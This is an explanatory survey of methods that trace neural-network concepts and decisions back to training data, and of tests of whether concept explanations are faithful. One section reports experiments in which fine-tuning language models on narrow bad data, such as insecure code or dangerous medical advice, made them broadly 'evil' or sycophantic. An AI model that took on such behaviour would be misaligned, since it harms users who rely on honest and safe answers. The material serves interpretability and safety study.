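In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the training images from which a network had learned a concept. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on a random tenth of ImageNet, then trained a linear probe for each concept on the activations at one layer. The probe and the layers up to that one together form a classifier, so they could apply a method for attributing predictions to training data. They used TRAK, which compresses each example's gradient by random projection and combines the scores from several networks, here 20. An image's score for a concept was its average effect on the probe's predictions over the validation images.

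One concept was "snakes", which covers 17 ImageNet classes. The other, "high-low frequencies", is a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. For "snakes", the highest-scoring images at deep layers showed whole snakes, while those at an early layer showed textures common in snakes. This fits the usual view that early layers represent simple patterns.

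Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images for a concept, retrained the networks and trained new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even when 10,000 images, roughly 8% of the training set, were removed. The set contained only about 2,200 snake photographs, so the largest removal could have included all of them. They conclude that networks learn a concept from many examples and do not depend on a select few.

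That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. If TRAK had ranked the images badly, removing its top choices would also have had no effect. Removing every snake photograph would help settle this, because a drop in accuracy would suggest that TRAK had ranked the important images too low. The new probes also learned from the full set of labelled snake photographs, including any that the retrained network had never seen. If the network had learned about scales and curves from lizards and ropes, a probe may be able to use those features to find snakes even if the network had never trained on one. The validation set for "high-low frequencies" had only 20 images, so a single probe's accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points.

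If learning is spread across many examples, even perfect scores for single examples can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network trained on $m$ examples of a concept has an error rate of $10/m$ in detecting it, capped at 50%, the rate from guessing. The table compares a common concept with a rare one.

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 50 |
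| Error with all of them | 1% | 20% |
| Increase in error when one is removed | 0.001 points | 0.41 points |
| Sum of these increases over all examples | 1 point | 20 points |
| Increase in error when all are removed | 49 points | 30 points |

Adding up the single-example scores makes the rare concept's examples look 20 times as important as the common concept's, although removing the common concept's examples does more damage. Each score is correct, so a better estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not fix this mismatch.

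### Scoring examples by their effect on a concept

*Concept Influence* takes the ordinary influence formula and replaces the test loss with the activation along a concept direction $v$, which is $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$. The score of training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the concept on the test input. The paper omits the minus sign from this formula, but the simpler scores below depend on it.

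Tracing the activation of a concept direction, rather than the loss, is meant to avoid selecting training examples that merely share wording with the answer. A harmful answer about revenge may also mention privacy and identity checks, and the loss depends on all of those words. The activation of an "evil" direction depends mainly on the property of interest, if the direction represents that property well.

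The formula reduces to a projection in a few steps. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, and with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix,

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,J_z^\top\, g.$$

Replacing $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $-v \cdot g$. The vector $-g$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to fit the training response better. One can approximate it by the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the model's own response $y'$. This gives the "projection difference",

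$$v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right].$$

Dropping the second term gives the "vector filter", $v \cdot a(x,y)$, which is just the concept's activation on the training example.

*Concept Influence* describes these scores as first-order approximations, but they rely on large simplifications. One of them replaces the matrix $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$, which describes how a change learned from $z$ carries over to the test input, with the identity. This removes the test input from the formula, so the scores rank the training examples the same way for every decision.

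The main experiments used two language models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Fine-tuning such models on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make them behave badly in unrelated conversations. Each of the four fine-tuning datasets was half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistaken arithmetic, depending on the dataset. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained model for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

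Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the ratings. Scoring by concept separated the data better than ordinary influence functions did for both models and both traits. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them. With insecure code, Qwen's "evil" rating was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected part. The simple scores also did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as it did with extreme opinions. On arithmetic mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

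Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full concept formula, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap between those methods and the other two is wider.

On real data, the fastest method did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67, but an "evil" rating of only 0.8. Choosing a concept as the target seems to have been useful here, but the experiment provides no evidence that the inverse Hessian is worth computing.

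These are language models, not classifiers, and the score ranks training examples, not concepts, since the analyst chooses the concept beforehand. In a bottleneck classifier, the linear label predictor would connect the two. If removing example $z$ changes the concept values by $\Delta\hat c_j$ and the label predictor stays fixed, the score for class $k$ changes by

$$\Delta s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\Delta \hat c_j.$$

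Suppose that in the earlier model, with weights of 1 for stripes and 0.5 for hooves, removing a training photograph lowers the stripes value by 0.02 and raises the hooves value by 0.01. The zebra score then falls by 0.02 through stripes and rises by 0.005 through hooves, for a net fall of 0.015. An analyst could see which photograph mattered and which concept it acted through. The net figure leaves out the photograph's effect on the label predictor's weights.

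A further experiment in *Concept Influence* does rank concepts, by automating the search for a shared property. It groups the training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activate and adds up the influence in each group. For an answer that encouraged violent revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highest. Scoring by the "evil" direction instead ranked the history of slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. Removing whole groups and retraining also changed the model's "evil" rating more when the groups were ranked by the concept-based scores. These rankings show which subjects in the training data strengthen a concept, not which concepts support a decision.

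### Training examples and internal components

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to single components of small language models. They replaced the test loss with a measure of how well the component performs its function, and computed the gradients and the Hessian only for that component's parameters. They mainly studied the induction head, which helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Removing up to 10% of the training samples, chosen by influence, delayed the formation of these heads, and repeating such samples sped it up. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. The influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as XML code.

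The heads nevertheless reached similar strength eventually. They kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during part of training. This agrees with the diffuse learning that Konz and colleagues proposed for images. It also suggests that influential examples may have more effect on when a network learns something than on whether it learns it. A comparison of fully trained models would not show an effect on timing.

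Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, came closer to tracing a concept's importance. They fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama 3.2 3B's tendency to refuse a request from 75 sparse autoencoder features, so each coefficient is analogous to a label predictor's weight. They then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the coefficients, which shows which examples make a concept count for more in the decision. But the regression was a poor model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer.

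### Removing a known property and trying to recover it

Unlike the experiments above, a November 2026 study of small language models by Sindlinger and colleagues first established which training examples a decision needed, then checked whether those examples had high influence scores. They split the training text into sentences that contain a chosen property and sentences that do not, then trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without the property. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item, they ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten contained the property.

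Four of the properties were grammatical, and each test item paired a correct sentence with a slightly different incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels much of the influence due to what the two sentences share.

The comparison covered three methods. Gradient similarity uses no Hessian, TrackStar estimates curvature from how the gradients of the training and test sentences vary, and K-FAC uses the factored approximation. All three rescale the gradients to equal length, so the scores measure how well two gradients align, not the size of a leave-one-out effect. The table gives the results for the largest training set, which has 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences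 that had the property.

| Example of the property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Items lost / gained by filtering | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 / 1 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 / 1 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 / 49 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
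| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 / 103 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three methods on every grammatical property, so curvature seems to help here, but its success rate ranged from nearly nine sentences in ten to three in ten. A keyword search found sentences with "himself" and similar words every time and did as well as K-FAC on the "which" questions, but it did worse than K-FAC on the other two properties.

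Sindlinger and colleagues also tested facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. Even with the best methods, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact on the main corpus, and at most 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on this test. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two parts. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23". The researchers' explanation is that the rescaling gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

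The facts were also a less reliable test. Filtering Wikipedia made the model lose 261 facts but gain 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer, such as Warsaw, can stop it competing with the right answer to another question. The two models also saw their training data in different orders, and each comparison used only one random seed. If chance and side effects cause about as many losses as gains, more than half of the 261 facts may not have depended on the removed sentences, and influence scores could not be expected to point to those sentences for those facts. The test was much more reliable for "There are few cars" and similar items, where the model lost 69 and gained only 1. The scores also did best on these items.

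A top-ranked sentence that lacks a grammatical property may still help a model learn it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and most of the other sentences that K-FAC chose for the grammatical properties were related in similar ways. Sindlinger and colleagues cite further evidence from William Dai and others (2026), who found that removing influential sentences that grammatical filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

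Even the sentences that K-FAC correctly recovered may not show that a decision depended on reflexives in general. For "The boy hurt himself" and similar items, 96% of these sentences contained the same reflexive word as the test sentence, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the decision depended on the word "himself" instead.

Subtracting the incorrect sentence also matters. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for "There are few cars", the "which" questions and the facts, but much worse for the other two properties. An analyst explaining a single decision usually has no such matched pair. For the zebra photograph, the analyst would need a picture of the same animal without its stripes.

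## Tests of whether the concepts themselves are sound

Even an exact estimate of how removing the concept "striped" affects a classifier will mislead if the unit labelled "striped" represents something else. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) gives a small example from a classifier that detects pain in sheep's faces. Across twelve test images, the model labelled six noses "extended-V" that annotators had marked "shallow-U". Each time, the label added between 0.25 and 0.37 towards the "no pain" class. An importance score for "extended-V" could correctly describe the unit's contribution to the output, but not the importance of that nose shape, because the unit had learned some other visual cue that was common in pain-free sheep.

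### Units that carry more than their concept

The sheep classifier shows concept leakage, in which a concept unit carries information about the class that the concept's labels do not contain. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how this could happen in a classifier of cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so neither concept distinguishes them. But the concept predictor may give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, and the label predictor can use that difference to separate the two classes.

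Suppose cats get 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs get 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. A label predictor with a weight of 20 on fur and −20 on tail then gives cats a "cat" score of 1 and dogs a score of −1. Setting fur to 0 lowers a cat's score by 19, so fur looks decisive under the fixed-model score. If the label predictor is refitted without fur and the tail values stay the same, the formula 37 − 40 × tail again gives 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The refitted score for fur is therefore 0, which is correct because every dog has fur too, so fur does not distinguish cats from dogs.

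In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can occur even when the two stages are trained separately. They trained a concept predictor to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5 on a dataset with every 4 and 5 removed. They then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. The true concept labels were always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A concept's predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs between a 7 and a 6, for example.

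*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) relates leakage to the information-theoretic distinction between sufficient and minimal representations. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The usual concept loss trains a unit to predict its concept but does not penalise it for carrying extra information.

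Joint training can make the problem much worse. On CUB, Havasi and colleagues trained a joint model with a concept-loss weight of only 0.01. It named the right species for 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%. When they trained the stages independently, species accuracy was lower, at 72.8%, but the model got every concept right for 48.1% of photographs.

Leakage can also hide an important concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended equally on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive when at least two were present. They trained a joint bottleneck model on only two of the concepts. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.999, although the best possible AUC from the two true concept labels is 0.875. The units for the two named concepts also contained information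 about the missing one, and each could predict it with an AUC of about 0.75.

A refitted score for that third concept would probably be close to zero, because the model hardly needed a separate unit for it. Refitting corrects one error caused by leakage by giving a unit less credit for class information that other units can supply, but it can introduce another by making an important concept look dispensable when other units have absorbed it. When there is leakage, a high refitted score is therefore better evidence that a concept matters than a high fixed-model score, but a low refitted score is weak evidence that it doesn't.

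### Checking for leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a leakage test that requires one training run. The tester shuffles the lists of concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the image or its class, and retrains the model. If predictions depend only on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a label-free bottleneck model, which gets its concepts without human annotation, showed strong leakage.

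Another check, which requires no retraining, is to replace the predicted concept values with the true ones and measure accuracy again. More accurate concepts should improve the predictions, so a drop suggests that the label predictor was using information in the predicted values other than the concepts themselves. When Havasi and colleagues did this, their jointly and sequentially trained models quickly got worse. This result matters for the influence method of Hu and colleagues, which assumes sequential training.

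Comparing probabilities with yes-or-no values is less reliable on CUB. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H(y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the class $y$ that remains when the yes-or-no concepts $c$ are known. The other term is the uncertainty that remains when the predicted probabilities $\hat c$ are known as well. CUB's species-level labels give each species its own list of concepts, so knowing the list leaves no uncertainty about the species. With those labels as $c$, the measure is zero whatever the units have learned.

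Saralajew and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. A simple classifier correctly identified the species in 69.0% of photographs from the concept probabilities of a joint CUB model, and in 68.5% from the same values rounded to yes or no. A model that recognises the species can fill in all the concepts listed for it, so the small difference does not show that the units represent their named concepts.

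### Reducing leakage through training

Havasi and colleagues proposed passing only yes-or-no values to the label predictor and predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. On CUB, this model got all the concepts right for 81.4% of photographs and the species right for 81.7%. Correcting its concepts also improved its species predictions. But the two accuracies are almost equal, as one would expect if the model mostly recognised the species and inferred the concepts from it. Yes-or-no values prevent the label predictor from using small differences in probability, but they do not ensure that the concept predictor bases each concept on the right part of the bird.

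*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes leakage to concept lists that leave out information needed to predict the class. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that such lists are normal in practice, so a model with no leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper's aim is to control leakage by adding a term to the training loss:

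$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\right].$$

One test measures the model's error in predicting the class when every concept unit is set to its true value. This error is lower when the model stores additional information where correcting a concept will not erase it, and when it responds properly to the correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. A low-leakage model reached 47.6% accuracy. A second model, with 500 additional unlabelled units and trained with the new term, reached 73.3% and detected the concepts about equally well. The second model's five largest label-predictor weights for each species shared an average of 4.31 entries with those of the low-leakage model. Two low-leakage models trained with different random seeds shared 4.45. Without the new term, the overlap fell to 2.01.

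This is good evidence that training can preserve a ranking of concepts by their weights in a fixed model, for a whole class. It gives much less reason to trust refitted scores, because if an analyst removed one of the 22 concepts and retrained the model, the 500 unlabelled units could take over its role. Every named concept might then look dispensable. A user of such a model should also report how much of each class score comes from the unlabelled units.

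### Concepts defined by different photographs

A concept direction depends on the images used to find it, as in the earlier example of a "cat" direction that nearly matched the direction for colour. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence by explaining the same ResNet18 scene classifier with two probe datasets of concept-labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal.

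One method names each unit after the concept that activates it most strongly. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names depending on whether the concepts came from the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another method fits a simple model to predict the network's decisions from the labelled concepts. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal.

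They also compared concept directions, the kind used in TCAV, for 32 concepts. The directions detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k and Pascal directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. (The paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087.) At a similarity of 0.08, a class score that depended only on one direction and rose at a rate of 1 along it would rise at a rate of only 0.08 along the other.

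Two directions with low similarity can still give similar results on real images if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the activations rarely vary. A user can check this by projecting the activations from the same photographs onto both directions and comparing the results, then repeating the concept ranking with each direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

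Refitting makes a poorly estimated direction harder to notice. Suppose the estimated "dog" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.08 with the true one. Subtracting the estimated direction from the activations leaves more than 99% of the true direction's squared length, so retrained later layers could still detect dogs. The refitted score would be near zero however much dogs mattered to the classifier. Two bad directions might both get refitted scores near zero, whereas their fixed-model scores would probably differ and reveal the problem.

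Bottleneck models do not need a probe dataset, but their units depend similarly on the training labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CUB model in which each concept score comes from a single small patch of the photograph, so they could see which part of the image determined the score. With species-level labels, the patch lay near the correct part of the bird 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. With per-photograph labels, it did so 59% of the time for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Because the head is a good clue to the species, species-level labels make it a good clue to every concept listed for that species. Removing "striped back" and refitting would not correct this, because the new model would learn from the same kind of labels.

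A user can check a single unit by blurring the relevant part of the bird and seeing whether the concept score falls more than when a random part is blurred. Saralajew and colleagues applied this test to a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector but shows the user only one score. Blurring the relevant part lowered the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random part. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model used the bird's parts in ways that its concept scores barely reflected.

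### Concepts that are hard to learn

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network recognises the objects first and then the room. That is less plausible if the objects are harder to recognise than the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well models recognise concepts with how well they recognise the classes those concepts are meant to explain. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true examples above others, adjusted for how common the true examples are. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a large probe dataset, and 37.5% for the scenes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for bird species.

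The comparison somewhat favours the scene classes, because their figures come from a network trained to recognise them, while the concept figures come from a linear model on another network's activations. However, using activations from a scene network made little difference. Some concepts with low scores may also have noisy labels.

A user can run the same comparison before ranking concepts and leave out any that are harder to detect than the class. The score of a badly learned concept is hard to interpret even after refitting. If the concept's unit is mostly noise, removing it and refitting will change little, and the low score will reflect poor detection as much as low importance. The fixed-model score can still be large if the noisy unit has a large weight.

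People also find long lists of concepts difficult. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the list had 8 entries, but 57% when it had 32. A full ranking of CUB's 112 concepts is therefore hard for a person to check against the photograph.

### Concepts that rebuild only part of the activations

Methods that discover concepts automatically usually rebuild a network's activations from the concept values. If the original activations are $h$, the rebuilt ones are $\hat h$, and the class score is linear with weights $w$, then

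$$s = \hat s + w\cdot(h-\hat h),$$

where $\hat s$ is the score from the rebuilt activations. The concept scores explain $\hat s$. The remainder belongs to no named concept, so if the network gives "zebra" a score of 10 and the rebuilt activations give 6, the ranking leaves 4 points unexplained.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a limit on this remainder. Averaged over a chosen set of images as a root mean square, the error in the network's output is at most

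$$L \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

where $L$ is the most that the later layers can magnify a change in the activations. For one class score from a linear final layer, $L$ is the length of $w$. If the step that rebuilds the activations is linear as well, the concepts' occlusion scores and a constant add up exactly to the rebuilt class score. This guarantee applies to class scores and not to probabilities.

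In tests on a ResNet-50 network, the actual error just before the final layer was about a quarter of the limit. When the rebuilding step was nonlinear, the limit on how far the contributions could be from the original score was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error, which is too loose to be useful.

Concepts that reconstruct the activations perfectly can still be ranked differently depending on which directions the discovery method finds. In the earlier example with stripes and hooves, the values were $(2,2)$ and the weights $(1, 0.5)$, so the concepts contributed 2 and 1. A discovery method could also find the directions "stripes and hooves together" and "stripes without hooves", which rebuild the activations exactly but contribute 3 and 0. The guarantee covers the total in both cases, but it cannot show which concepts the network uses or, as Kůr and colleagues note, what the concepts mean.

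Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test the importance scores more directly. Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's value by its importance for a class, adds the results, and compares the totals with the network's outputs for every class. They first tried it on explanations whose quality they already knew. SURF found no error when the directions and importances came from the network's own final layer, and large errors when they replaced the importances with random numbers. An earlier measure gave both explanations a perfect score because it rebuilt the activations without using the importances.

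They then tested seven discovery methods on a ResNet-50 with five concepts per class. The error in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
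| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Network's own directions, random importances | 0.862 | 97.5% |
| Random directions and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Checking whether an explanation picks the same top class as the model is a poor test, since an explanation with random importances did so 97.5% of the time. The sparse autoencoder was the most faithful method, but its errors were substantial. The test may be too strict for CRAFT, whose Sobol indices have no sign and measure shares of variance, so multiplying them by concept values is unlikely to reproduce a class score even if they rank the concepts correctly. SURF also applies only to the final layer.

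Refitting does not recover the information lost in reconstruction. When Kůr and colleagues trained new prediction layers on the discovered concept values, the error fell by at most about 9%. This kind of refitted score compares two models that both lack the missing information, so it is further from the original prediction than a fixed-model score. If the new layers also receive the unexplained part of the activations, they may use it to replace the removed concept, which would make the refitted score too low.

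A user can check an individual explanation with one extra pass through the final layer, which gives the class score rebuilt from the concepts. Subtracting this from the original score gives the part the concepts don't explain, which belongs in the ranking as a separate entry. If two concepts differ in importance by less than this remainder, a more complete set of concepts could easily reverse their order.
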